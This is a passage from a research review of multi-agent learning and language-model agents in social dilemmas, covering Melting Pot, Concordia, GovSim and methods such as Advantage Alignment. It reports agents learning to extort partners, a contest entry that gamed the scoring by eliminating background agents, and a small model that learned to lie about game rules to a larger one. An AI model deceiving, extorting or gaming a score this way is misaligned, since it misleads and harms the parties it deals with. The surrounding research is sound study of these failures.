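More variety helps most when the training partners behave like those an agent meets later, because an agent improves its responses only to behaviour it has encountered. Qiu and colleagues give the example of two hunters that always shot a stag together in training. If one of them is then paired with a partner that hunts only hares, it goes after the stag alone and catches nothing, although it could have caught a hare. Training with a hare hunter might prevent this, while training with fifty more stag hunters would not.

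Researchers can't observe future partners during training, so they use proxies for how well the training population covers them. *PopGen* (2026) compares several methods from work on coordination. One adds earlier versions of each partner to cover different levels of skill. Another adds partners that earn low rewards when they play with the existing ones, which encourages incompatible conventions. *PopGen* itself measures differences between behaviours with an embedding model, which turns each behaviour into a list of numbers.

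These measures suit games in which partners want the same result, such as cooking together. In a social dilemma, a partner that earns little with the others may be following a new convention or may be defecting. Training returns are also ambiguous, since an agent that always cooperates and one that reciprocates earn the same among cooperators. So far, there is little theory to help resolve these ambiguities. *Maestro Open Ended Environment Design for Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that chooses maps and co-players together, but its guarantees are for two-player zero-sum games.

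### Inferring what kind of partner one has

An agent trained with varied partners needs a way to tell them apart. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small recurrent networks that could use the whole history of a match to choose their next move. The networks played a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs R = 1, S = −1, T = 2 and P = 0. Each agent played half its matches against another learner and half against a partner with five fixed probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The researchers drew these probabilities at random and did not tell the agent which kind of partner it had.

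Some of these random partners make cooperating worthwhile. Cooperating lowers the agent's score by 1 point, and the partner's cooperation raises it by 2. If a partner responds only to the agent's last move, the agent gains by cooperating when this raises the partner's chance of cooperating next by more than about one half. Roughly one in eight random partners of this type meets that condition. The pool of best replies that starts from a random mover contains no partners that meet it.

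Agents trained on this mixture learned to cooperate with one another under two different learning algorithms. When Weis and colleagues removed the random partners, the agents learned to defect. They also learned to defect when the program told them at the start what kind of partner they faced. Further experiments suggest why:

1. Agents that trained only with random partners learned to work out their partner's strategy during a match and switch to a good reply.
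2. Weis and colleagues froze one of these agents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort its partner by influencing it to cooperate.
3. When two extorters trained together, each pushed the other to cooperate more during the match, and learning across matches reinforced the change.

An agent that knows it faces another learner has no need to adapt during the match, so its partner has no adaptation to influence. This explains why identifying the partner ended cooperation. The explanation fits all the results except some instability in the third step, where some pairs of extorters trained with one of the two algorithms later returned to defection.

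The agents could not have relied on Pavlov, because with these payoffs its single round of punishment takes away no more than the 1 point a defector gained. A memory of the whole match allows longer punishments, but Weis and colleagues do not identify the rule their agents finally used. Their main result is also for agents that trained together, so it does not show how well those agents would do in a swap test.

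Five numbers describe any strategy with a memory of one round, so the random partners could cover all such strategies. Strategies in Cleanup and Harvest can't be described with so few numbers. Drawing a policy network's weights at random would mostly produce agents that wander about, and training the partners produces only the behaviour that the learning algorithm finds. A designer who wants reciprocating partners in these games has to build them in, and so must guess in advance how future partners will reciprocate.

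## Tests with unfamiliar co-players

Lanctot and colleagues found in Laser Tag that agents that trained together can lose much of their reward with partners from another training run. Most experiments on cooperation would miss this because they test agents only with their training partners. Leibo and colleagues built Melting Pot to detect this loss and released the first version in 2021 with 21 games and about 85 tests.

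### Familiar worlds, unfamiliar agents

Each test, or scenario, combines a substrate and a background population. The substrate is the physical world of a game: its map, its objects and the rules for how things move and grow. The background population is a set of agents that the researchers trained beforehand. Anyone testing a learning method can train their own agents, the focal population, in the substrate for as long as they like, but never with the background population. At test time, the focal agents stop learning and play alongside background agents. They have already trained in the substrate, so if they do much worse than in training, the likely cause is the unfamiliar co-players.

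Leibo and colleagues compare this with the position of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company can't know in advance whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, and they have to drive well in either case. Melting Pot therefore has three kinds of scenario:

- In resident mode, focal agents outnumber background agents. This tests whether a group's cooperation survives a few strangers.
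- In visitor mode, background agents outnumber focal agents. This tests whether newcomers can work out how the others behave and fit in.
- In universalization mode, there are no background agents. The tester draws one agent from the focal population and fills every place in the game with copies of it, to see what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

The score is the focal per-capita return, which is the average return of the focal agents:

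R̄ = (R₁ + … + Rₘ) / m

Here m is the number of focal agents and Rᵢ is the expected return of focal agent i. Suppose four focal agents in Cleanup collect 10, 6, 4 and 0 apples, while three background agents collect 30 each. The score is 5, and the background agents' 90 apples do not count.

### How researchers make the strangers

The background agents, which the researchers call bots, also learn by reinforcement, but from rewards chosen to produce a particular behaviour. A designer can make a bot that cleans by rewarding it each time it removes waste. For more complicated behaviour, the designer trains one network to pursue several goals and writes a short program that switches between them. One bot in Cleanup cleans only while other players are cleaning. The researchers then watch each bot play 10 to 30 episodes with other bots and discard the bots that do not behave as intended.

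*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to over 50 worlds and over 250 scenarios. It also let players in the same game have different roles, such as preferring different colours of berry. *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) used three of these worlds, including Cleanup, to test whether a single network can play several distinct characters.

The Cleanup scenarios in version 2.0 show how much the best behaviour depends on the company:

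| Focal agents | Background agents | What works best for the focal agents |
|---|---|---|
| 3 visitors | 4 that clean a great deal and rarely eat | Eat apples and never clean |
| 4 residents | 3 that eat and never clean | All clean at once, so that apples grow faster than the free riders can eat them |
| 3 visitors | 4 that switch between cleaning and eating every 200 steps | Clean while the others eat |
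| 6 residents | 1 that cleans whenever at least two others do | Have at least two agents clean some of the time |

No fixed habit does well in every row. An agent that always cleans wastes effort among the altruists, and a group that never cleans gets nothing from the bot in the last row.

### The 2021 experiment

Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms: A3C, V-MPO and OPRE, which was designed for games with several agents. Each had a selfish version and a prosocial one. They left out the prosocial version in purely competitive games, where it makes no sense because the group's total reward is always zero. For each algorithm and world, they trained one group of as many agents as the game has players, for a billion steps per agent.

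Scores were put on a common scale, with 0 for the worst agent in each scenario and 1 for the best. These limits usually came from an agent that moved at random and an "exploiter", a selfish A3C agent trained directly in the test scenario with the background agents present.

Selfish agents did better than prosocial ones on average. The main exception was Cleanup, where only prosocial agents learned to do better than chance. Reward sharing helped agents learn to produce a public good, but it could also leave them unprepared for partners that did not share their values. V-MPO had the highest average score, but the three algorithms were about equal in mixed-motive games. There was only one training run for each algorithm and world, so small differences could be due to chance.

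### Four kinds of failure

The clearest cases of exploitation came from two games in which players collect tokens and then fire a beam at one another to settle a matrix game. Each player cooperates and defects in proportion to the tokens it holds, so one with three "cooperate" tokens and one "defect" token plays 75% cooperation. If the payoffs were those of the Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1, that player would earn 0.25 points against an opponent with only "defect" tokens, who would earn 3.25. Players can't see one another's tokens, so they can recognise a defector in advance only by watching what it collects.

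In Melting Pot's Stag Hunt and Bach or Stravinsky games, prosocial A3C and OPRE agents scored about as well in training as selfish ones, but close to random in the test scenarios. In Bach or Stravinsky, players want to make the same choice but disagree about which. Leibo and colleagues explain that the prosocial agents had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. Peysakhovich and Lerer had found that a prosocial agent in a Stag Hunt can lead its partner to hunt, but their partners were still learning. Melting Pot's bots don't learn during the test, so an agent that keeps trying to hunt with a defector keeps scoring poorly.

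This result did not hold in version 2.0, where prosocial agents were among the best in the Stag Hunt, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the open version of Commons Harvest, though they still did worse than selfish agents on average. Agapiou and colleagues had added scenarios, improved two of the algorithms and trained three groups per world instead of one, so it is unclear which change reversed the result. The safest conclusion is that defectors can exploit prosocial agents when there are enough of them, which depends on the scenario.

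Agents can also fail with partners that are willing to cooperate but do so differently. In the berry game that Vinitsky and colleagues used, berries of a colour ripen faster the more common that colour is. In one scenario, four focal agents that prefer red berries join twelve bots that plant green. When every bush is unripe, the number of berries that ripen per step is proportional to the sum of the squares of the colours' shares of the field. If all 348 bushes are green, the sum is 1. If the focal agents keep a quarter of the field red, the sum is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, so 37.5% fewer berries ripen per step.

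In one scenario of a cooking game in version 2.0, an agent that moved at random earned more than any trained agent. The bots were competent cooks, and the random agent stayed out of their way while the trained agents interfered with them. The trained agents had hardly learned to cook, though, so the interference may reflect a lack of skill as much as incompatible habits.

Division of labour causes a different problem. Suppose seven agents train together in Cleanup, and two learn to clean while five learn to eat. The group does well because all seven are present in every training episode. In a test, however, Melting Pot draws each focal agent independently, so the same agent can appear twice and another not at all. With four focal agents, the chance that none is a cleaner is (5/7)⁴, or 26%. In universalization mode, five of the seven possible draws produce a group with no cleaners.

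Leibo and colleagues saw this problem in a game where players carry molecules around to keep two chemical cycles running. OPRE agents did well in training and in the other scenarios but badly in universalization mode, because some had learned roles that depended on others playing different ones. The protocol is designed to penalise such specialists, which is fair only if the designer can't control which agents take part. Specialisation would be a problem for a company whose cars work only in a fixed mixture of types, but not for a team that always works together.

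Several scenarios also test whether a group that cooperates well still does so when a single selfish agent joins it. In Boat Race, six players cross a river in pairs, eight times. A pair moves fastest if both paddle, but a player who paddles while its partner flails loses 0.5 points. In one scenario, five focal agents share the boats with one bot that only flails, so one of them has to row with it in every race. The equivalent danger in Harvest is an agent that takes the last apple from each patch.

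There is less evidence for this failure than for the others. The summaries of results in the two Melting Pot papers do not describe a group whose cooperation collapsed because of one defector. The closest evidence comes from the Cleanup scenario with three free riders. Even exploiters, which trained with those free riders for up to a billion steps, did no better than agents that moved at random. But these exploiters were selfish, so they may never have learned to cooperate.

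### The 2023 contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 contest that invited other researchers to improve on earlier results. Each team submitted one focal population for each of four games: Cleanup, the berry game, an eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma with tokens, and a game about claiming territory. Teams could practise on 22 public scenarios. The final ranking used 51 unseen scenarios, with 80 episodes of each. A score above 1 meant that a team had beaten the best earlier baseline.

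Of the 23 teams in the final, eight scored above 1. The winning team wrote a separate set of rules for each game instead of using a learned policy. The rules included a search method for finding the shortest path and a way to tell focal agents from background agents. The team tested the rules in practice scenarios and adjusted them where they did badly. Trivedi and colleagues think that this worked because the games' rules are fairly easy to understand, and that trained agents would have an advantage in more complicated games.

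Several high-ranking teams had focal agents that scored high at the expense of the background agents, which scored low. This was especially common among teams with hand-written rules. A recording from the territory game shows two focal agents removing the only background agent and then dividing the territory. If the territory is split equally, removing the third agent raises each focal agent's share from a third to a half, so the focal score rises by 50% although the group gains nothing.

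The Southampton programs in the 2004 rerun of Axelrod's tournament had also recognised and favoured one another. The scoring rule allowed this in both contests, and the Melting Pot organisers admit that they had not planned for it. They had assumed that trained agents would not exploit the difference between focal and background agents, and had not considered hand-written agents. They had also chosen scenarios in which agents could do well while helping the others, but this did not rule out doing better by harming them.

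The two top teams excelled in some games and did badly in others. In an analysis of eight teams, the winner was the worst at the Prisoner's Dilemma, the contest game closest to a textbook social dilemma. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that future contests should rank teams separately for each game, make the final scenarios more different from the practice ones, and use several measures of welfare.

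### Which abilities earned the points

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, used the contest's results to estimate how much of each entry's success came from cooperative ability. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the abilities it demanded, such as reciprocity or following conventions. Tešić and colleagues kept seven of these demands. For each entry, they estimated its ability at a demand, meaning its chance of success when the demand is present, and its base chance, meaning its chance of success when the demand is absent. The predicted score for a scenario is the product of seven factors, one for each demand.

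For example, an entry with a base chance of 0.9 and a reciprocity ability of 0.5 has a predicted score of 0.5 × 0.9⁶, or about 0.27, in a scenario that demands only reciprocity. In a scenario with no demands, its predicted score is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. Because the factors are multiplied, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in another.

Higher-scoring entries had higher base chances, so they did particularly well in scenarios that demanded no cooperation. Some low-scoring entries were better than some of the leaders at reciprocity and at following conventions. Tešić and colleagues suggest that the leading teams may have specialised in scenarios where cooperation brought little advantage. They add that this could be true of some trained entries as well as the hand-written winner.

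This supports the organisers' suspicion, but the estimates are somewhat indirect. Some demands applied to few scenarios. Others, such as teaching and sanctioning, always occurred together, so the data can't separate their effects. Tešić and colleagues also dropped demands that were not associated with lower scores. If the leading entries were skilled at meeting one of those, that skill would raise their estimated base chance of success and look like success without cooperation. The model doesn't account for which game a scenario belonged to, although the leading teams were much better at some games than others.

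### Language-model agents in Concordia

Many of the same organisers then ran a contest for language models, which Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. Concordia is a text-based simulation in which agents read a description of their situation and write what they want to do. Another language model, the Game Master, decides what happens and tells the agents.

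All 25 teams had to use the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so that no team could win by paying for a better one. The teams wrote the code around it, which determined, for example, what the agent remembered, what it calculated and which questions it put to the model before acting. Agents played in resident and visitor modes in five settings:

| Setting | What happens | The conflict |
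|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then play the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or the Stag Hunt | Keep one's word or take the gain |
| Pub Coordination | Friends choose a pub, and some pubs close unexpectedly | Go to one's favourite or stay with the group |
| Haggling | Merchants agree on the price of fruit | Push for a better price or close the deal |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers decide each day whether to strike | Earn today's wage or help to raise everyone's |
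| State Formation | Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders | Satisfy one's own village or contribute to the common defence |

To avoid rewarding selfish skill, the organisers designed most scenarios so that an agent would do well only by finding gains that it could share with others. The final used 14 scenarios that the teams had not seen. The average score was 0.426, where 0 is the lowest possible score in each scenario and 1 is the highest. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline called the "rational agent". Average scores were close to 0.9 in the easiest scenario and far lower in most others.

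The agents did worst in scenarios that the organisers had judged beforehand to need persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Each of these requirements lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Persuasion separated the best agents from the baseline more than any other skill, while the weakest agents were especially poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour. Smith and colleagues also found that some agents lost track of their task, made selfish decisions or did not follow the strategy in their own code.

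These labels partly identify settings as well as skills. In the published list, every setting except Haggling needs persuasion, only Reality Show needs convention following, and only Pub Coordination needs coordination. If Reality Show was hard for some other reason, the agents would appear to be weak at convention following. The results are therefore better evidence that the agents had trouble in certain settings than that they lacked certain skills.

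Many teams also reported that their agents did much better in the practice scenarios than in the final. They may have fitted their code too closely to the practice settings, or the final may have been harder. Gemma 2 was a small model even in 2024, and much stronger models are now available. The experiment is therefore a weak guide to how current models would score, though it is useful for learning how to test such agents.

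The ranking changed when the finalists played one another. The organisers used Elo ratings, which are based on wins and losses. In the first round, the leader had 1,588 and the eventual winner, in fourth place, had 1,564. On the usual Elo scale, the leader should therefore win about 53% of matches between the two. In the final round, the winner came first with 1,561, and the earlier leader came last with 1,433, below the organisers' baseline agent. Part of the change could be noise, because other ways of combining the first-round results put the eventual winner anywhere from second to thirteenth. But an agent can also do well with the organisers' co-players and badly with other teams' agents, just as the ranking in Axelrod's tournaments depended on which strategies entered.

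### What a high score can hide

The focal score does not distinguish between an agent that helps its co-players and one that free-rides on them. In another Cleanup scenario, two focal agents join five bots that start cleaning only when enough others do. Once the bots are cleaning, they prompt one another to continue, so the focal agents can stop cleaning and eat. Agapiou and colleagues describe this as safe free-riding. It may be a sensible response to those bots, but people would not welcome an agent that learned this behaviour from interacting with them.

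As a partial remedy, Leibo and colleagues had already proposed in 2021 that the background agents' average return be reported as well. Background agents usually earned more with prosocial agents than with selfish ones. In Chicken, prosocial visitors greatly increased the background agents' return but made it slightly less equal, because not every background agent found a visitor to partner with or exploit. The 2023 contest ranked teams only by the focal score, so teams got no credit for raising the background agents' return.

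The common scale from 0 to 1 can also be misleading. In several scenarios of version 2.0, the exploiter did no better than the random agent, so a modest result could look nearly perfect. In Coins, where a player loses points when its co-player takes coins of its colour, random agents got large negative scores. If random agents scored −100 and the best agent scored 5, two agents that defected and scored 0 would each get a scaled score of 0.95. Agapiou and colleagues report that agents got strong scaled scores in Coins for this reason, although none had learned to cooperate.

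The background agents are unfamiliar to the agents under test, but their behaviour comes from a designer's idea of what a free rider, an altruist or a reciprocator would do. Researchers check this behaviour mostly against other bots. Agents that cope with all the background agents might still fail with people, who have many more ways to cooperate and to cheat. The contests reduced this problem by keeping scenarios secret. The 2024 contest reduced it further by having agents from different teams play together, since nobody had designed those partners as tests.

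Neither the focal agents nor the bots learn during a test. Agents can still respond to earlier events in an episode, for example by retaliating or changing partners, but the score doesn't measure effects that take longer. The main benefit of Lerer and Peysakhovich's approximate tit for tat was that a selfish partner learned to cooperate with it over many games. A bot with a fixed policy can't do that, so the score doesn't reflect an agent's ability to get learning partners to cooperate.

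Researchers can also train a challenger specifically to defeat an agent, which a frozen bot cannot replace because it never learns to exploit new weaknesses. A soccer policy trained by Littman beat a hand-written opponent in most games, then lost every game to such a challenger. Training a challenger is a way to search for the co-player an agent handles worst, rather than testing it with one particular background agent. Researchers have begun to train challengers against language models too.

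## Training language models in social dilemmas

A small network starts a game with more or less random moves, whereas a language model starts with habits from human text and its developer's training. Researchers therefore study how a language model initially behaves in a social dilemma and how reinforcement learning in that dilemma affects its habits.

### Before any training in the game

GovSim (Piatti et al., 2024) is a commons game like Harvest, but language models play it in words. The models act as fishermen who share a lake, and they alternate between choosing a catch and discussing it. *Theory of Scene* (2026) explains the arithmetic. The lake holds up to 100 units of fish, and the fish left after each harvest double, up to that limit. The game ends after 12 rounds or when fewer than 5 units remain. If five agents take 10 units each, the 50 left grow back to 100, so they can repeat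 this catch every round. If they take 15 each, the 25 left grow to only 50, and the same catch empties the lake in the second round.

Few of the models in Piatti and colleagues' experiment kept the fish stock from collapsing. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that most failures came from models that could not work out the long-term effects of their harvests. Even agents that find a remedy may not adopt it, however. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), a successor to GovSim, five agents wrote rules for their fishery as short programs and voted on them. They proposed rules that would have saved the group, including some that removed members, but voted those rules down.

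How often a language model cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma depends on the model and on how much of the game's history it is given. In experiments where models did not write out their reasoning, *The Memory Curse* (2026) found that Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters cooperated in almost every move, however long the history. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 99% of moves when given one past round and in 25% when given 80.

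Tewolde and colleagues told every model in their four dilemmas to maximise its own points. In games played once, only GPT-4o, an older model, cooperated often, doing so about half the time in most of the games. The models averaged 0.07 in these games, on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates. Reputation raised the average to between 0.23 and 0.32, repeated play to 0.59, a mediator to 0.70 and binding contracts about payments to 0.80. In theory, all of these arrangements except the simplest form of reputation can support full cooperation equally well, so the differences come from how the models handle them.

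### Three games for training

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters in three two-player games of ten rounds each. One was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Because the models' training text probably describes this game, the researchers left out its name and called the two moves A and B.

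In Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls. An item is worth 1 or 10 points to a player, and at least one kind of item is worth more to one player than to the other. Both players see all the values. Without discussion, each player requests some number of each item. If the requests exceed the supply, the game divides the items in proportion to the requests.

Trust-and-Split hides the values and lets the players talk. A round goes as follows:

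1. Each player receives a private hand: rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10 points, and the other values each at 1.
2. Each player in turn sends one message, which can say anything.
3. Both players say at the same moment how many coins they want, and the game divides the coins by the same rule as in Split No-Comm.
4. Both players see the hands and the requests before the next round.

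In Trust-and-Split, neither player knows what the coins are worth to it until it learns the other's hand. If both tell the truth and the winning hand takes all ten coins, the winner earns 100 points and the loser nothing. Each player wins half the time, so each averages 50 a round. If both always ask for everything, each gets five coins, worth 50 or 5 points, and averages 27.5. If one always asks for everything and the other follows the honest rule, the greedy player averages 52.5 and the honest one 25. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player gains only 2.5 points a round by being greedy with an honest partner, but each player earns 22.5 less when both are greedy than when both are honest.

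### Ordinary training makes the models greedy

The ordinary training used a multi-agent form of GRPO, a policy gradient method that scores an attempt by comparing it with other attempts at the same problem. This is practical for a single question, but in a conversation each message changes everything after it, and sampling many replies at every turn would take too much computation. Piche and colleagues instead ran several complete games with the same random hands and item values. They scored each game by its return minus the average return of the others, so that luck with the hands did not count as skill. Each model played against itself, and each player maximised its own return.

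Every model family tested (Qwen, Llama and Gemma) became greedy in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all models started above the payoff for mutual defection and gradually fell to it. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly earned more than greedy players do before falling back, while Llama and Gemma started low and moved directly to greedy play. In Split No-Comm, the models learned to ask for as much as possible of every item, even items worth more to their partner. In Trust-and-Split, they truthfully told each other their hands and then asked for all the coins.

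The cause is the same one that leads small independent learners to defect. In Trust-and-Split, agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards earned 49.9 each, close to the maximum of 50, while greedy agents earned 27.5 each. But when Piche and colleagues paired the two kinds, the cooperators earned 17.5 and the greedy agents earned 50.6. The cooperators earned less than the 25 that the honest rule would have given them, so they probably gave up coins even in rounds when they held the winning hand.

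### A small model that learned to cheat a larger one

The researchers then trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters against GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters, whose weights they kept fixed. The small model lost at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to earn more than its opponent in Trust-and-Split, and the gap kept growing.

One of its tactics was lying about the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock, so the coins were worth more to it and its opponent should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims. In the transcripts, it reasoned about the arithmetic but did not consider that its partner might be deceiving it. GPT-5 nano also believed a false account of the rules after about 150 training steps, though the cost of using that model limited the experiment to one run.

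Both larger models were set to low reasoning effort and might have detected the lie with more reasoning. Neither could learn from one game to the next, whereas a developer might update a deployed model after complaints. The greedy models lied only to a trusting opponent. They had been honest in self-play, probably because lying gains nothing from a partner that will ask for every coin anyway.

### Advantage Alignment

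Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment, a method that Duque and colleagues had developed for small networks, to train language models to cooperate without letting greedy partners exploit them. It is a form of opponent shaping, in which an agent accounts for how its behaviour affects its co-player's. LOLA, the best-known early method, calculates the co-player's next learning step, but the computation this takes grows with the square of the number of parameters, making it impractical for language models. Advantage Alignment needs only a small change to the score that each round receives.

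An advantage is how much better a round turned out than expected. For player 1 in round t, the method replaces the advantage A¹ₜ with

A¹ₜ + βγ × A²ₜ × Σ γ^(t−k) A¹ₖ

where A²ₜ is the partner's advantage, the sum runs over the earlier rounds k, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the new term. The sum measures how well player 1 has done lately. If it has done well, the new term rewards actions that help the partner. If it has done badly, the term rewards actions that hurt the partner.

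Suppose β is 1, γ is 0.9, and a generous action loses player 1 one point and gains its partner three. If player 1's advantage in the only earlier round was 2, the action scores −1 + 0.9 × 3 × (0.9 × 2) = 3.86, so player 1 becomes more likely to take it in that situation. If the earlier advantage was −2, the action scores −5.86 and becomes less likely. The rule therefore teaches a form of reciprocity without anyone defining which moves count as cooperation. Training requires access to both players' rewards, but the trained agent sees only what an ordinary player would.

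In half the training games, Piche and colleagues also used an earlier version of the agent as the opponent, so that the agent did not adapt only to its latest self. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model eight times in each game. The table gives average points per round for each pair. The cooperators in Split No-Comm follow a fixed rule, and those in Trust-and-Split are the agents trained on summed reward.

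| Pair | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment with a cooperator | 134 to 102.7 | 44.9 to 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment with a greedy agent | 82.0 to 86.5 | 26.2 to 30.0 |
| Cooperator with a greedy agent | 68.3 to 141.7 | 17.5 to 50.6 |
| Greedy agent with itself | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with one another and lost only the first round to a defector. In Trust-and-Split, they earned 26.2 points against a greedy agent, 1.3 fewer than a greedy agent would have earned against the same opponent. Piche and colleagues also trained a new agent against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent. The new agent could not exploit its opponent and learned to cooperate, as selfish learners had against Lerer and Peysakhovich's version of tit for tat in Coins.

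The table also shows the trained agents taking more than their share from cooperators, which Piche and colleagues describe as partial exploitation. In Trust-and-Split, the two of eight runs that failed and produced greedy agents could account for all of it. If those two agents treated cooperators as the ordinary greedy agents did, the other six must have averaged about 43 points to the cooperators' 44. In Split No-Comm, the same calculation still leaves the trained agents ahead, by about 131 points to 114.

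### Which parts of the method mattered

Piche and colleagues removed one component at a time, with three runs for each version. The figures are average points per round in self-play.

| Version | Prisoner's Dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No earlier versions as opponents | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No comparison with games that share the same hands and values | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
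| No alignment term | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Only the alignment term was necessary in every game. Training against earlier opponents kept agents from becoming greedy in Split No-Comm but made no clear difference in Trust-and-Split. There, comparing games with the same hands mattered far more, because random hands otherwise made it hard to tell a good message from a lucky deal.

The bottom row bears on a result that Weis and colleagues found in small networks. They argue that mixing in partners with random strategies should also work for the large models behind today's AI systems, which already adapt to what they see during a conversation, but they tested only small networks. Earlier versions of the same language model were evidently not varied enough to have the same effect. Nearly all would have been greedy or becoming so, so the agent met few partners that made cooperation worthwhile.

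Advantage Alignment was also unreliable. Besides the two greedy runs in Trust-and-Split, two runs in Split No-Comm stayed at the greedy payoff and one run in the Prisoner's Dilemma was unstable. In the failed runs, the probabilities used for learning stopped matching those of the text the model had produced. The updates then distorted the model's language, and it began to break the required answer format. With the settings used for Qwen, all three runs of Olmo 3, a model from another family, broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed text.

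The settings may explain part of this, since nobody tuned them for Olmo. For Qwen, the researchers chose a different strength β for each game, from 0.5 to 2. The agents turn greedy if β is too low, but if it is too high, an agent can raise the alignment term by doing badly itself, because the product of two negative advantages is positive. So far, the method has worked for one model family, in two-player games with tuned settings.

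### Rewards for moral conduct

Designers can also reward a model directly for conduct they consider moral. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) did this with a 2-billion-parameter model in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Their utilitarian reward was the sum of both players' payoffs, and their deontological (duty-based) reward penalised the model for defecting against a player that had cooperated in the previous round.

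These rewards lead to different policies. A utilitarian agent has the same objective as a prosocial agent, so it should always cooperate and is as exploitable as the agents trained on summed reward in Trust-and-Split. The duty allows retaliation but doesn't require it, because an agent isn't penalized for either move against a defector. If the agent also receives the game's payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, and the penalty exceeds 1 point, it does best to cooperate with a player that keeps cooperating and defect against one that keeps defecting.

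Tennant and colleagues also used moral rewards to make a model unlearn a selfish strategy. They report that some of the moral strategies their models learned carried over to several other matrix games. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training was long and the test games were very similar to the training game, so the tests do not establish that the models had learned a general principle. The objection is fair, because a model that has learned to prefer one of two moves in a payoff table may do the right thing in another such table for reasons unrelated to morality.

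Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, trained larger models with moral rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma and found mixed results on an ethics benchmark, a test further from the games. The accuracy of a 27-billion-parameter model fell from 78% to 66.5%, while that of a 9-billion-parameter model rose from 81% to 83%.

### Penalties for exploitation

Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, do not reward morality but subtract three penalties from an agent's payoff:

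J = u − λₑe − λ꜀c − λₓx

Here u is the agent's payoff, e is what hostile opponents gain at its expense, c is how often it colludes with a willing partner, and x is the harm to others, such as the points a pair loses by not cooperating. The λs weight the penalties. The estimates of u, e and c come from play against separate groups of opponents. The first penalty guards against exploitation, a weakness of agents trained on summed reward, and the other two discourage the agent from doing well at someone else's expense.

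The researchers first trained two small models on examples of expert play, which made them easier to exploit, and then applied the penalties. They report that the result was safer than the original model in four of five games. The clearest success was in Kuhn poker, which is purely competitive and so not a social dilemma. In early runs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the exploitation score fell only from about 0.33 to 0.31.

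The method as printed also cancels the exploitation penalty. GRPO subtracts a group's average score from the score of each attempt, so a penalty that is the same for all of them has no effect. If two attempts earn 3 and 1 and each loses 2 points, their scores relative to the average are still +1 and −1. Arumugam and colleagues point this out and write that they calculate the penalty separately for each attempt, but their printed algorithm calculates one penalty for all the attempts against an opponent and then subtracts the group's average in each round. Either their code differs from the algorithm, or the improvements came from something other than the penalties.

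### Free-riding and a false sign of cooperation

In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) built a game in which one agent can help another only at its own expense. Each of two agents must choose among several options, one of which is unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which, by paying a fee and giving up a safe reward of 0.35 points, and it can then post a warning.

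In one version, a script played the partner, and the agent received a share of a team prize worth 1 point. With a fee of 0.1, the agent loses 0.45 points by finding out, so it gains only if its share exceeds 45%, although the team always gains. Malenfant varied the fee and the share over 3,015 decisions per model. GPT-5.6 Sol followed its private interest almost exactly. Claude Opus 4.8 switched close to the predicted point but still paid the fee in 46% of the cases where doing so lost it points, and Claude Fable 5 paid in 98% of them. When asked, all three had correctly identified the choice that earned them more points, so the two Claude models were not simply making mistakes. Some of their written explanations mentioned the loss and put the other agent's safety first.

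Malenfant then optimised the models' instructions, but not their weights, for the game's overall score. With Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta, team success rose from 22% to 100%, but the share of agents that paid to find out the danger fell from 51% to 0.3%. In this version of the game, the unsafe option always had the highest visible value, and the new instructions relied on this pattern. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant broke the pattern and to zero when Malenfant reversed it. A rising group reward is therefore weak evidence that agents have learned to help one another, and researchers also have to check what the agents did to earn it. Perolat and colleagues did this in Harvest and found that tagging, not restraint, had preserved the apples.

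### Prior habits, language and deception

Much of what researchers learned from small networks holds for language models. Independent training produces greedy agents, training on summed reward produces agents that a greedy partner can exploit, and a reciprocating partner can teach a selfish learner to cooperate. Results also vary from one training run to the next.

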